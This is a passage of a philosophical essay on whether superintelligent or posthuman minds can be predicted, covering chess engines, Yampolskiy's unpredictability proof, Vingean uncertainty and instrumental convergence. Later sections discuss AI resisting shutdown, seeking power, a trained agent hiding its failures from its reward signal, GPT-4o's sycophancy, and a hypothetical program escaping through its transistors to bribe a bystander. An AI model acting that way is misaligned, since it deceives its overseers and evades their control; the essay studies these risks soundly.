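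Hanson responded to worries about capacity by arguing that humanity as a whole doesn't have the limits of a single person. Sullivan had heard that nobody fully understands a Boeing 747, but thousands of people together understand it well enough to build it. A similar effort might work on a posthuman mind, although such a mind, unlike a 747, could redesign itself while people were studying it.

### A modest self over a vast society

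Perhaps we would only need to understand a small part of such a mind. In Vinge's level-headed picture, a superhuman has a self no greater than ours. He borrowed the details from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who described the mind as a society of many simple agents. A superhuman would have a far more complicated society, with an "apex agent" at the top making decisions based on what the lower agents sent up.

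Sullivan usefully compared superhuman minds to large companies. The head of a company is an ordinary person, but her decisions rest on more information-processing than any one person could do. He even said that such organisations are already superhuman intelligences, and that much of what people expected from the singularity has therefore already happened.

A conversation with a superhuman's apex agent might reveal the superhuman's aims but leave most of its decisions unexplained. Similarly, an outsider who gets to know a chief executive well may learn what she wants and how much risk she will accept, but would need the reports on her desk to predict which factory she will close. Humans would still learn much more about the superhuman than a goldfish can learn about us, and for some forecasts the aims may matter most.

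### Bats, monkeys and closed minds

Philosophers have given reasons to think that there are things we could never understand, however much time we had. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), Thomas Nagel pointed out that bats perceive the world mainly by sonar, which resembles none of our senses. You can imagine having webbed arms and spending the day upside down in an attic, but this only tells you what it would be like for you to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat. Nagel thought there were facts about the bat's experience that humans might never be able to state or comprehend. He added that intelligent Martians might be equally unable to conceive of our experience, but would be wrong to conclude that we have none.

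Nagel's argument is persuasive about experience, but it has little to do with forecasting. A biologist can predict that a bat will turn towards a moth without knowing how the echo feels to the bat. To challenge forecasting, Nagel would have to show that some behaviour depends on experience in a way that no outside description could capture, which he doesn't try to do.

Colin McGinn proposed a broader limit in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if it can't form the concepts needed to grasp that property. Monkeys are closed to the property of being an electron, even though electrons are real. McGinn thought that humans are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. He argued that we can't form a concept of that property from introspection, which shows us consciousness but not the brain, or from examining the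 brain, where we don't observe consciousness. If McGinn is right about even one property, Deutsch is wrong, and posthumans might have many concepts that we could never acquire.

Daniel Dennett replied to McGinn in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that monkeys don't even understand questions about electrons, whereas we understand questions about consciousness. He also argued that if people can understand an endless variety of sentences, they should be able to understand the sentences that state the answer. This second argument is weaker than it looks, since most of us have understood every sentence on a page of philosophy and still failed to follow the reasoning. But Dennett is right that monkeys are a poor model for creatures that can say what puzzles them.

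Even if McGinn is right, forecasts made with the concepts we have might still succeed. The macaques at the Uluwatu temple in Bali presumably have no concept of tourism, but they have learned that if they steal a visitor's sunglasses, someone will offer them food to get the glasses back.

### Could a mind be impossible to translate?

Donald Davidson argued that we can't make sense of a wholly alien mind in the first place. He was writing about the idea that different cultures or eras might have different "conceptual schemes", in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), but his argument would apply to posthumans too. It goes roughly like this:

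1. If a creature's whole way of thinking were alien to ours, we couldn't translate its language into our own.
2. To show that its noises are a language at all, we have to work out what some of them mean.
3. We can only do that by assuming that the creature mostly believes what is true by our lights, and so mostly agrees with us.
4. So any evidence that it has a language is also evidence that we can translate a good part of it.

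Davidson's example uses two kinds of sailing boat, the ketch and the yawl, which differ in the position of the smaller mast. If a ketch sails past and your friend admires the "handsome yawl", you may conclude that he uses the word differently from you, because you assume that he can see the boat as well as you can. You could not identify this disagreement about a word without agreeing about the boat. Davidson thought that all disagreements depend on agreement in this way, so we can make sense of partial failures of translation but not of a total one.

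If this is right, the extreme form of the goldfish argument is confused, because we could partly understand anything we had reason to call a mind.

Nagel raised a good objection to Davidson's argument in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagined people who never develop mentally beyond the age of nine, and who therefore can't understand general relativity. If there were nobody else in the world, a philosopher among them could use Davidson's reasoning to argue that they could in principle understand everything. The philosopher would be wrong, and we might be making the same mistake. The objection doesn't make total untranslatability any more plausible, since we can talk to nine-year-olds about many things. But the partial failures of translation that Davidson allows could include everything a forecaster wants to know.

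In *Posthuman Life* (2014), Roden calls a view "bounded" if it holds that all agents must meet certain conditions that we can know in advance, such as sharing a world with us or having beliefs that others could interpret. Davidson's argument supports a bounded view. Roden defends "unbounded" posthumanism, which holds that we know of no such conditions and so can't set limits in advance on how strange posthumans might be.

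One source of supposed limits is phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience from the inside. Edmund Husserl and others hoped careful reflection would reveal the structure that any experience must have. Roden replies that some of our own experience is "dark", meaning it affects how we feel or act without making us better at describing it. For example, people can tell apart far more shades of colour side by side than they can recognise an hour later. Our sense of time may also have a fine structure that reflection can't reveal. If we can't discover the structure of our own experience by reflection, we can't say what structure every possible experience must have.

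This is a good argument against limits that come from reflection, but it doesn't show that posthumans would actually be strange. It also doesn't fully answer Davidson, who relied on the interpretation of speech. To answer him, Roden needs his broader account of agency, on which something can be an agent if it functions independently and puts other things to use, whether or not anyone can say what it believes. Davidson might then be right that an untranslatable thing has no mind in his sense, but it could still be dangerous, for example if it took over the power grid.

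Roden doesn't think that anything is uninterpretable by humans in principle. He thinks we may have to make posthumans to find out what they are like, which is part of what he means by their "disconnection" from us. His worry in 2010 that we could not understand posthuman thoughts seems to contradict this, but it may mean either that no human ever could or only that nobody could in advance. The second claim is more plausible, and it is enough to make forecasting difficult.

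### What insects know about us

Hal Finney challenged the assumption that prediction requires understanding. People on the Extropians list often said that posthumans would be to us as we are to insects. Finney pointed out that insects probably don't understand anything, so the comparison has to be about something they can do. Evolution has given insects a kind of model of the world, which lets a butterfly, for example, find flowers and avoid predators. Finney proposed asking whether insects' models successfully predict humans in the models' own terms.

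Finney thought that insects predict human behaviour reasonably well. Butterflies flee from large animals, including people, and some people do try to catch them. Fleas, lice and cockroaches have lived off us for thousands of years. So even if we are like ants to posthumans, we might be able to draw some simple and correct conclusions about how they will behave.

The butterfly is an even better example than Finney suggests, because butterflies were presumably fleeing large animals long before humans existed. The rule they evolved therefore works on humans, even though humans played no part in shaping it. Lice are a less helpful example because they adapted to us over many generations, and human forecasters would want accurate predictions sooner than that.

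But butterflies have no rule for insecticide, or for a farmer who ploughs up their meadow, and these are much greater threats than people with nets. Their model works only where humans behave like other large animals. Our own models might similarly predict many posthuman actions correctly but miss the one that mattered most to us.

### Learning from machines that outplay us

People can already study machines that beat them at particular tasks, and one experiment tested whether experts could learn from such a machine. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became far stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev, McGrath and colleagues (2025) searched the program for ideas that human players might not have.

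The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the space of the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with a worse line it had considered, and looked for a simple direction that separated the two. They kept a concept only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and it seemed more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

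In the human test, four leading grandmasters first tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated the concepts. Then they saw AlphaZero's choices, with lines of play but no explanation in words. Finally, they tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
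| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but each was tested on few positions. The percentages correspond to 12 positions per stage for three of the players and 16 for the fourth, whose gain was a single position. Together, the players went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24 out of 52. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's answers, so some of the gain may have come from practice, or from learning that the puzzles had unusual solutions.

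Because Schut and colleagues filtered out concepts that another program couldn't learn from examples, their experiment can't show what share of AlphaZero's ideas humans could grasp. It is still decent evidence that humans can grasp some superhuman chess ideas, but that is compatible with McGinn's view.

In mathematics, people can check a machine's ideas as well as imitate them. If you know the cost of each possible cable link between a set of towns, the cheapest network that connects them all is called a minimum spanning tree. For decades, computer scientists wanted a method of finding it that makes no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of links. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper that gives one on November 23, 2026. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) discusses the paper in a blog post titled *I've been drinking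 wine in my kitchen*.

The three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". The AI was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and their role was to verify, simplify and clarify its ideas. Aaronson says this use of AI has become standard in his field.

This is good evidence for Hanson and Deutsch. Human experts had failed to find the method for decades, but three of them could understand and even simplify it once they had it. However, the problem was a human one, and the experts already had the concepts they needed to state it and recognise a solution. A posthuman mind might work on problems we have never thought of, with nobody checking that the answers make sense to us.

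### Understanding afterwards and predicting beforehand

As Nielsen remarked, we can understand something without being able to predict it. In 2002, for example, Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a method for solving the spanning-tree problem and proved that it was as fast as any non-random method could be, to within a constant factor. They understood every line of it but couldn't say how fast it was.

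Nielsen gives an example from physics. In 1982 researchers proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only elementary facts about quantum mechanics that physicists had known since the 1920s. Apparently nobody had reached this conclusion before then. If it can take us half a century to notice a consequence of a theory we already have, we shouldn't expect to foresee the discoveries of a mind that doesn't exist yet, even if we could follow all of them afterwards.

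This weakens both the goldfish argument and the replies to it. Hanson, Sullivan and Deutsch may be right that posthumans could explain themselves to us, but a forecaster needs the explanation in advance. And even if we couldn't understand posthumans, we might still predict them in some respects, as butterflies predict us.

Understanding a mind's decision only afterwards can still help people predict its next one. The grandmasters' answers counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's, so the grandmasters were in effect predicting the program's moves. They got a quarter right at first, and nearly half after seeing a few examples. People who lived alongside posthuman minds might improve in the same way, by watching what the minds did and correcting their expectations. But AlphaZero stayed the same while the grandmasters studied it. Observers of a posthuman mind that kept redesigning itself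 would have to learn faster than it changed.

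## Can we predict what a smarter agent will achieve if not what it will do?

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero got better at guessing its moves, but a simple argument suggests they could never have learned to guess them all. If you could always predict a chess engine's moves, you could make those moves yourself and play as well as the engine. So if you play worse than the engine, you can't predict all of its moves.

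Vinge ran into this problem as a writer. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed, opens with his account of it. He never wrote his "important" story about the first human with amplified intelligence, but he once tried something similar, and the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author has to decide what the character does next, and an author who could do that properly would be as clever as the character. (In practice, authors cheat. They can spend a month on a plan that the hero thinks up in a second, and then arrange the plot so that it works.)

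The chess argument holds only if you can predict the engine's move in any position you might reach, before your clock runs out. Someone who had memorised one of the engine's games could predict every move of that game, but could no longer do so once an opponent played differently.

### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned this argument into a general impossibility proof. He claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take, even if they know its final goals. The proof is a single short paragraph, and its steps are these:

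1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. So that person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. This is a contradiction, so nobody can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.

If step 1 of the proof means that the person can predict every decision, then denying it means only that the person will fail to predict at least one. The proof doesn't establish whether that will be one decision in a million or nearly all of them, or whether the missed decisions will matter. Yampolskiy accepts that people may still do better than chance by using statistical methods, though he expects them to struggle most with very advanced systems in unfamiliar domains.

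The proof also depends on what "smart" means. A postal chess player who takes three days over each move may well predict every move of a mediocre engine that takes a tenth of a second. If being smart includes being fast, she isn't as smart as the engine, so step 3 is false. If speed doesn't count, step 3 holds, but then step 4 describes a mind whose decisions no person could match in any amount of time. Vinge believed that such strongly superhuman minds were possible, and Deutsch would deny it. The proof can't settle that dispute because it assumes they are possible.

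Now suppose the predictor has a copy of the program. Dennett (1971) pointed out in *Intentional Systems* that someone who knows exactly how a chess computer and its program work can predict its reply to any move by following the program's instructions, provided the machine doesn't break down. This person needn't be any good at chess. Step 3 fails again, unless we count the person and the copy together as one very smart system. But that system isn't a person, so step 4 doesn't apply to it.

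To predict what Bob will do, Alice needs only slightly more computing power than he has, according to Aaronson's *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). She can't expect to manage with much less than Bob has, because the time hierarchy theorem shows that no general method can simulate programs that run for n² steps in significantly fewer than n² steps.

A copy of the AI would help an opponent as well as a spectator. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) contains a theorem that no AI can outperform a human in every game if the human is rational, has access to the AI's strategy, and has a mind that the AI can't program or read. Without that access, the human has to respond to a guess about the AI's strategy, which may be wrong. So superiority and unpredictability do seem to be linked, but only while the weaker party lacks a copy.

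The copy can't help people forecast what the world will be like after a posthuman mind appears, though, because running a copy of a superintelligence means that one already exists. The copy would also need the same information as the original. In chess that is just the position on the board, but a mind acting in the world responds to everything it sees. And if the original hears about the prediction, it can make it false by doing something else, which is why Aaronson calls this an unusual sort of knowledge.

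Finally, the proof doesn't rule out predictions that are only roughly right. Yampolskiy himself cites encouraging work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. The only way to find out exactly what some of these grids will do is to run them, but Israeli and Goldenfeld found that their large-scale behaviour can follow simpler rules that leave out the small details, so it can be predicted without running every step. Similarly, a forecaster can get a good Brier score without predicting every action, as long as she gives sensible probabilities for the outcomes people ask about.

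### Knowing the destination but not the route

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines that a friend is driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the friend will go at each junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived on the other side of the city and had to make different turns. To be this confident, he needs to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, can plan and drive well enough, and knows the city.

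Arbital uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being unsure what a smarter agent will do but confident of what it will achieve. As the agent gets smarter, we become less sure of its exact actions and more sure of their result. When Deep Blue's programmers made it better at chess than they were, they could no longer foresee its moves, but they still knew that it would try to win.

Chess ratings allow us to put numbers on this. If one player's Elo rating is d points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game is

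E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With a lead of 800 points, this is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Some of that score might come from draws. The chance of a win, w, is lowest if the stronger player never loses and draws every game that isn't a win. In that case E = w + (1 − w)/2, so w = 2E − 1, or about 0.98. The stronger player therefore has at least a 98% chance of winning.

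| Rating lead | Expected score | Chance of a win is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 200 | 0.76 | 52% |
| 400 | 0.91 | 82% |
| 800 | 0.99 | 98% |
| 1,200 | 0.999 | 99.8% |

Suppose the stronger player makes 40 moves and you have an even chance of guessing each one. (The grandmasters did slightly worse than that after studying AlphaZero, although their positions were unusually hard.) The chance that you guess all 40 is (1/2)⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. Even if you were right nine times out of ten, you would get the whole sequence only about 1.5% of the time. So you can be nearly certain who will win while having practically no chance of predicting every move.

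The table also shows that we can confidently predict a smarter agent will win only if its lead is large. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997, according to *Chess and Informatics*. That is 58% of the points, which by the formula corresponds to a lead of only about 60 rating points. A spectator who knew of that lead beforehand would still have been very unsure who would win a given game, and couldn't have predicted the moves either. The first posthuman minds might have a similarly narrow lead over the humans and institutions around them, which would make it hard to forecast either what they would achieve or what they would do.

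An obvious objection to this comparison is that "the stronger player wins" is a safer prediction because it covers an enormous number of possible games, while a list of 40 moves covers only one. One reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that nobody can easily calculate how a pinball will bounce off the bumpers, but everybody knows it will end up in the hole, and asked whether that really makes gravity a genius.

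Arbital uses a chess example to show what is different about a clever opponent. Suppose that in every position you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and that a program called RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. In any given position, your predictions for the next move are the same for both programs. But you should expect Deep Blue to beat you, and if you are a decent player, you should expect to beat RandomBlue.

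You should also react differently to a surprising move from Deep Blue than to the same move from RandomBlue. Deep Blue has probably found something you missed, which means you are in more trouble than you realised, whereas RandomBlue's lottery has probably produced a blunder. Your forecast of the result depends on knowing that Deep Blue picks its moves in order to win, and you can't recover that knowledge from your probabilities for the separate moves. (A reasoner who could calculate every line of play to the end could forecast the result from the move probabilities.) With the pinball, as another reader answered, the chances of each bounce are all you need to forecast the result.

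A third reader found none of this mysterious. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature for months, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather. This seems right, and the comparison helps in thinking about superintelligence because thermostats fail in familiar ways. A small heater won't keep a draughty house at 20°C in a blizzard. To predict the result, you need to know the system's goal and that the system is strong enough to overcome whatever works against it.

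### The intentional stance

Decades earlier, Dennett had distinguished three ways to predict a chess computer. From the "physical stance", you trace its electrical state forward using the laws of physics. From the "design stance", you follow its program and assume that the parts work. From the "intentional stance", you treat it as a rational agent, work out what it wants and what it knows, and predict that it will do whatever makes most sense. In 1971 he thought the best chess computers were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope was the intentional stance.

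Dennett (1981) argued in *True Believers* that this method is more powerful than people notice. A typical chess position allows many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering, so a predictor who can't tell which one a player will choose can still rule out most of the others. Nobody can predict exactly what a stock trader will buy and sell, but someone who knows the trader may be very confident that he won't buy shares in utilities today.

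Dennett considered this vagueness a strength, because a forecast that doesn't depend on the details can hold despite many accidents. He imagined a Martian who can calculate the path of every particle but doesn't think of humans as having beliefs or desires. The Martian and an Earthling watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She says that the caller is coming home within the hour with the boss, and asks for a bottle of wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon pull up with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating every turn and near-collision along the route, and the Earthling's success looks like magic to him.

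Another of his examples is closer to the present subject. Suppose the US secretary of state announced that he was a paid agent of the KGB. Although this would have no precedent and we might call its consequences unpredictable, we can easily predict that the president would meet the cabinet and dismiss the secretary, that reporters would write about it, and that their readers would send letters to the editor.

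Dennett is right that an unprecedented event can have predictable consequences, but predicting them takes much more than assuming that people are rational. We can predict what would follow the secretary's confession because we know what presidents, newspapers and wine shops are, and the confession would leave them all in place, which the arrival of a posthuman mind might not. A rational stranger who had never heard of a newspaper could know that everyone involved wanted to stay informed and still not predict the letters to the editor.

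In 1971 Dennett himself called intentional predictions of a chess computer "very precarious". They can fail because you don't know the machine's goals or what information it has, because its goals don't single out one best move, or because you aren't as good as the machine at finding that move. The last reason returns to the argument about copying an engine. It also makes it risky to rule out moves that look foolish, because a stronger player may have a good reason to give away the queen.

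A smarter agent's beliefs are probably easier to guess than its desires. Dennett's rule is to assume that an agent believes every truth that matters to it and that its experience has made available. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, published on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of AI systems that learn to predict the view from a webcam pointed at the sky. Any system that gets good at this will expect blue, grey or darkness, and never plaid, whatever method its makers used. So we can guess that a superintelligence would agree with us about the colour of the sky, but this doesn't help us guess what it would want.

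### From a chessboard to a civilisation

To predict what a smarter agent will achieve, we need to know its goal. Deep Blue's goal is to win at chess, so a weaker player can expect to lose to it without being able to predict its moves. But if your driver may be taking you either to the airport or to an abandoned warehouse, his skill only assures you that you will get to wherever he is going. Bostrom's 1998 comment on Vinge, which Yampolskiy quotes at length, suggests listing the values that influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears, and working out which world would contain the most of what each value favours. The real world will then probably settle into one of these. This is a sensible way to organise a forecast, but it requires precise values. An enormous variety of worlds might satisfy a vague goal such as Yampolskiy's example, "make the world better".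 It is also unclear whether anyone could learn a posthuman mind's goals beforehand, though some means, such as acquiring resources, may be useful for almost any goal.

Chess also has fixed rules. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent "cognitively uncontainable" in some domain if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds, and so can't say precisely what it can and can't do there. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board but easily containable in the wider world, since the novice knows it won't knock the board over.

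Noughts and crosses is so simple that even a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategy, provided the contest stays on the grid. But every game takes place inside the real world, which is much more complicated than the game. Yudkowsky imagines a program that uses its own transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet, and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human in the face.

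He calls an agent "strongly" uncontainable if it relies on facts we don't know, so that we wouldn't recognise its plan as good even if we saw it. People in the eleventh century could have understood cooling a house with river water, but they would have had no reason to think an air conditioner would work, even if you had shown them a sketch of one. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* raises the similar question of how well people in the tenth century could have set upper limits on twentieth-century technology. The comparison may exaggerate our ignorance, since we know far more physics than anyone did then. It is more convincing for human psychology, which Arbital also counts as a rich domain with rules we haven't discovered.

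Uncontainability, if anything, makes an agent more likely to reach its goal, because it has more options, but it makes everything else harder for us to forecast. A chess game can end in only three ways, all known before it starts. A forecaster of civilisation can likewise reduce any question to two answers, for example by asking whether more than a billion humans will be alive in 2200. But she can't list the ways either answer could come about, so she may have to give a probability close to an ignorant person's.

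Outcomes are also harder to predict when agents have conflicting aims. If two players have equal ratings, the formula gives each an expected score of 0.5, however good they are. Two evenly matched superintelligences with conflicting aims would therefore leave us unsure of both the moves and the result. Similarly, if a room has a heater set to 25°C and an air conditioner set to 18°C, you can't predict the temperature from the settings unless you also know which machine is more powerful.

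The agents might not be able to predict each other. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* cites a game theory result that players can't, in general, both be rational and correctly predict each other's strategies. In one children's game, two players each secretly choose heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If both knew what the other would choose, one of them would knowingly be choosing to lose, which would be irrational.

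But conflict doesn't make everything unpredictable. In the coin game, if both players choose at random, a spectator can forecast quite well that each will win about half the time. Bostrom thought that if there were many competing superintelligences, economic reasoning would let us predict some aspects of their behaviour. We might be able to predict something about prices, for instance, but not which superintelligences would prosper.

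Even if there were just one agent, with a known goal and overwhelming power, Vingean uncertainty would let us predict that it would reach its goal but not how, which leaves out much of what people want to know. The moves of a finished chess game matter only to enthusiasts, but a society's future consists largely of means and side effects. People who live between your friend's house and the airport care which streets he takes. Yampolskiy argues that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world, and that most of them are unsafe. He gives no way of counting paths, so "most" is hard to assess. Still, some routes to a good result would clearly be terrible to live through. An eleventh-century forecaster might have guessed that people would one day find better ways to cool their houses, but not that gases from their cooling machines would damage the ozone layer.

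Unlike a chess game, a civilisation also has no final position. Asking what the world will be like fifty years after the first posthuman mind is more like asking about the position after twenty moves than about the result. Even if one player were rated 800 points higher, you couldn't say which pieces would be on which squares by then, although you could reasonably bet that the stronger player would be ahead. Similarly, we have fairly good grounds for expecting a mind with a large enough lead over everyone else to hold power if it wanted power. Unless its goals were about humans, we have much less basis for saying how many of them would be alive or how they would spend their days.

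## What would still constrain a world run by posthuman minds?

People who reject the strong unforecastability claim usually point to something that would limit posthuman minds, or push them in a known direction, however clever they were. The main candidates are the values of their makers, the usefulness of power and resources, competition, the laws of physics, and the slowness of institutions. These support very different predictions, some of which conflict.

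### The makers' values

In 1998, Bostrom suggested that the world will settle into an end state containing as much as possible of what some influential value favours. Under what he called the "track hypothesis", once events are on the track to an end state, they continue until they reach it. For example, a superintelligence that valued only pleasure would gradually rearrange all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure. A forecaster would then need only a short list of plausible values to work out the possible end states.

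Bostrom saw that this would leave a lot out. It might be hard to calculate which physical structure produces the most pleasure, and harder still to imagine being part of it. He was more confident that the first superintelligence would have its makers' values, unless somebody made a serious mistake. He thought a superintelligence could want to turn the universe into park benches, but he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build such a superintelligence.

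Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. He adds that a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the digits of pi is probably easier to build than one that cares about human welfare. People might therefore try to build a machine with good values, fail, and get one with a goal as odd as making park benches, even though nobody wanted that.

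Bostrom still thought that we could predict a superintelligence's motives in three ways. If its designers can give it a stable goal, we can expect it to pursue that goal. If it began as a copy of a human brain, it may have inherited that person's motives, although the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. If we know nothing about its goals, we can ask which means would serve almost any goal.

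Design is hard because engineers mostly train AI systems instead of specifying the systems' goals directly, and training can instil the wrong goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a simple AI agent that earned rewards for having few dry tomatoes in view. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Researchers trained another agent to open chests with keys, but it learned to pursue keys for their own sake. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

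Thorstad points out that these were very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions much better. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It said no, and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understood what people want, but weaker evidence about how it would act, since it only had to answer a question.

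OpenAI's own experience with the same model is less reassuring. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o to make its personality feel more intuitive and effective, but the updated model flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Anyone who had predicted the model's behaviour from OpenAI's intentions would have been wrong, even though OpenAI knows more about training such models than almost anybody.

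So the makers' values support only a conditional forecast. If the makers of the first posthuman mind give it a known and stable goal, and no rival gets in its way, the world will probably end up with much more of whatever that goal favours. A forecaster today would also have to guess who the makers will be. Even people within a single company or government disagree about what is worth having, and a forecaster using the track hypothesis needs to know which of them will win.

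### Means that suit almost any goal

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and gather resources, whatever their makers built them to do. Even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off unless its designers took care to prevent this, because it couldn't win games while it was off.

Bostrom calls the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis. He lists five things that would help with a wide range of goals: staying alive, keeping the same goals, getting smarter, improving technology and acquiring resources. He concludes that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He avoids Omohundro's word "drives" because it suggests an inner urge, and people can do things that serve many different goals, such as filing a tax return, without feeling any urge to do them.

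Bostrom gives exceptions to most items on his list. An agent might change its own goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain, or stay ignorant because learning would take too many resources. It might even give up some of its cognitive ability, as the sea squirt does when its larva attaches itself permanently to a rock and digests part of its own brain. But a modest goal doesn't guarantee modest behaviour. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might make them and then use ever more resources to check that it had counted correctly.

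Bostrom's thesis is weakest in its step from "this would be useful" to "the agent will probably pursue it". In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow notes that being a billionaire would help with his goals, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad could use more money too, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

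Gallow then asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent, Sia, if we knew nothing about her desires. In his model, every way the world could turn out, W, gets a number D(W) for how well it would satisfy her. We draw these numbers at random, independently, and without favouring any world. Sia then picks the act A with the highest expected utility,

EU(A) = Σ P_A(W) × D(W)

where P_A(W) is the probability of W if she does A, and the sum runs over all the worlds.

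If Sia has only two options, random desires are equally likely to favour either. If she has more, she leans towards acts with predictable results. An act that could lead to many different worlds gets the average of many random numbers, which tends to be middling, so the act is rarely the best option or the worst. If the numbers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected utility of A has a standard deviation of

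σ × √(Σ P_A(W)²)

This equals σ if A's result is certain, and σ/2 if A could lead to any of four equally likely worlds. Suppose Sia must choose between one act whose result is certain and two acts that each have four equally likely results. She will choose the certain one about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30% of the time, which is a small lean towards certainty.

Gallow also found that, in many decisions, Sia is more likely to keep her present desires than to change them, which supports one item on Bostrom's list. She also tends to prefer choices that lead to more choices. Suppose she is offered ten different prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. If she cares only about which prize she gets, she will take the first only if it is her favourite of the ten, so the chance that she waits is nine in ten.

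In "Instrumental Divergence", J. Dmitri Gallow found no general tendency for a superintelligent agent with random desires to seek survival, resources, technology or intelligence. A preference for having more choices can even be dangerous. In a game of Russian roulette where the safe option ends the game and surviving a round brings another decision, such an agent may well pull the trigger.

This odd result suggests that random desires are a poor model of the minds people will build. Gallow lets Sia care about every detail of history, including which buttons she presses, so she is as likely to want to waste a fortune as to use it. People are more likely to build minds that care about results, such as cures or profits, and money helps with most of those. But this reply assumes something about what the minds will want, and Gallow's main point is that the argument for convergence needs an assumption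 of that kind.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney finds more support for Bostrom using a model in which agents care only about final outcomes. He treats an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities for them. Under three of his four definitions of "wider", an agent with random preferences is more likely to choose a position with more power than one with less. Staying alive usually counts as gaining power, as long as the agent could do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had died.

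But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what such an agent will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other nine are then equally likely. In position B, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/12, and the other nine have a chance of 1/12 each. Here is how two agents would fare:

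| Agent | Chance of a good outcome in A | Chance of a good outcome in B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: only one outcome is bad | 100% | 92% |
| Hard to please: only one outcome is good | 11% | 25% |

The agent that is easy to please should choose A, and the other should choose B. To predict the choice, we need to know something about what the agent wants.

The one exception is someone who could bring about any outcome with certainty, since they would be in the best possible position whatever they wanted. Tarsney therefore thinks that convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and much less informative about agents in a crowded world, where seeking power is risky and may mean giving up other things they want, such as a quiet private life.

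Thorstad points out that fears for humanity's survival depend on agents seeking so much power that humans permanently lose control, and he thinks nobody has established that they would. Alexander Turner and colleagues came closest in 2021, when they proved that in simple decision problems, most ways of assigning rewards favour keeping options open. These rewards therefore also favour avoiding shutdown, which the theorem represents as a single state that the agent can never leave.

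Thorstad replies by imagining Dreamland, which an agent can also never leave, but which contains a huge number of connected states. In all of them the agent does something harmless, like counting sheep. By Turner's way of counting, most rewards would now favour going to Dreamland. If you object that a sensible agent would see these states as much the same, then we can predict little about what agents will do by counting states, and the theorem gives us little reason to expect them to avoid shutdown either.

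This is a good objection to counting possible rewards, but it doesn't refute the ordinary argument. An agent with plans for next year has a reason to still be running next year, even if nobody can count the goals that would give it one. It would be surprising if a capable mind with long-term aims in the outside world placed no value on survival, information or resources. How far it would go to get them depends on what else it cares about. In Gallow's example, a mind's only goal is to fetch you a quart of milk as soon as possible, and conquering the world first would delay the milk.

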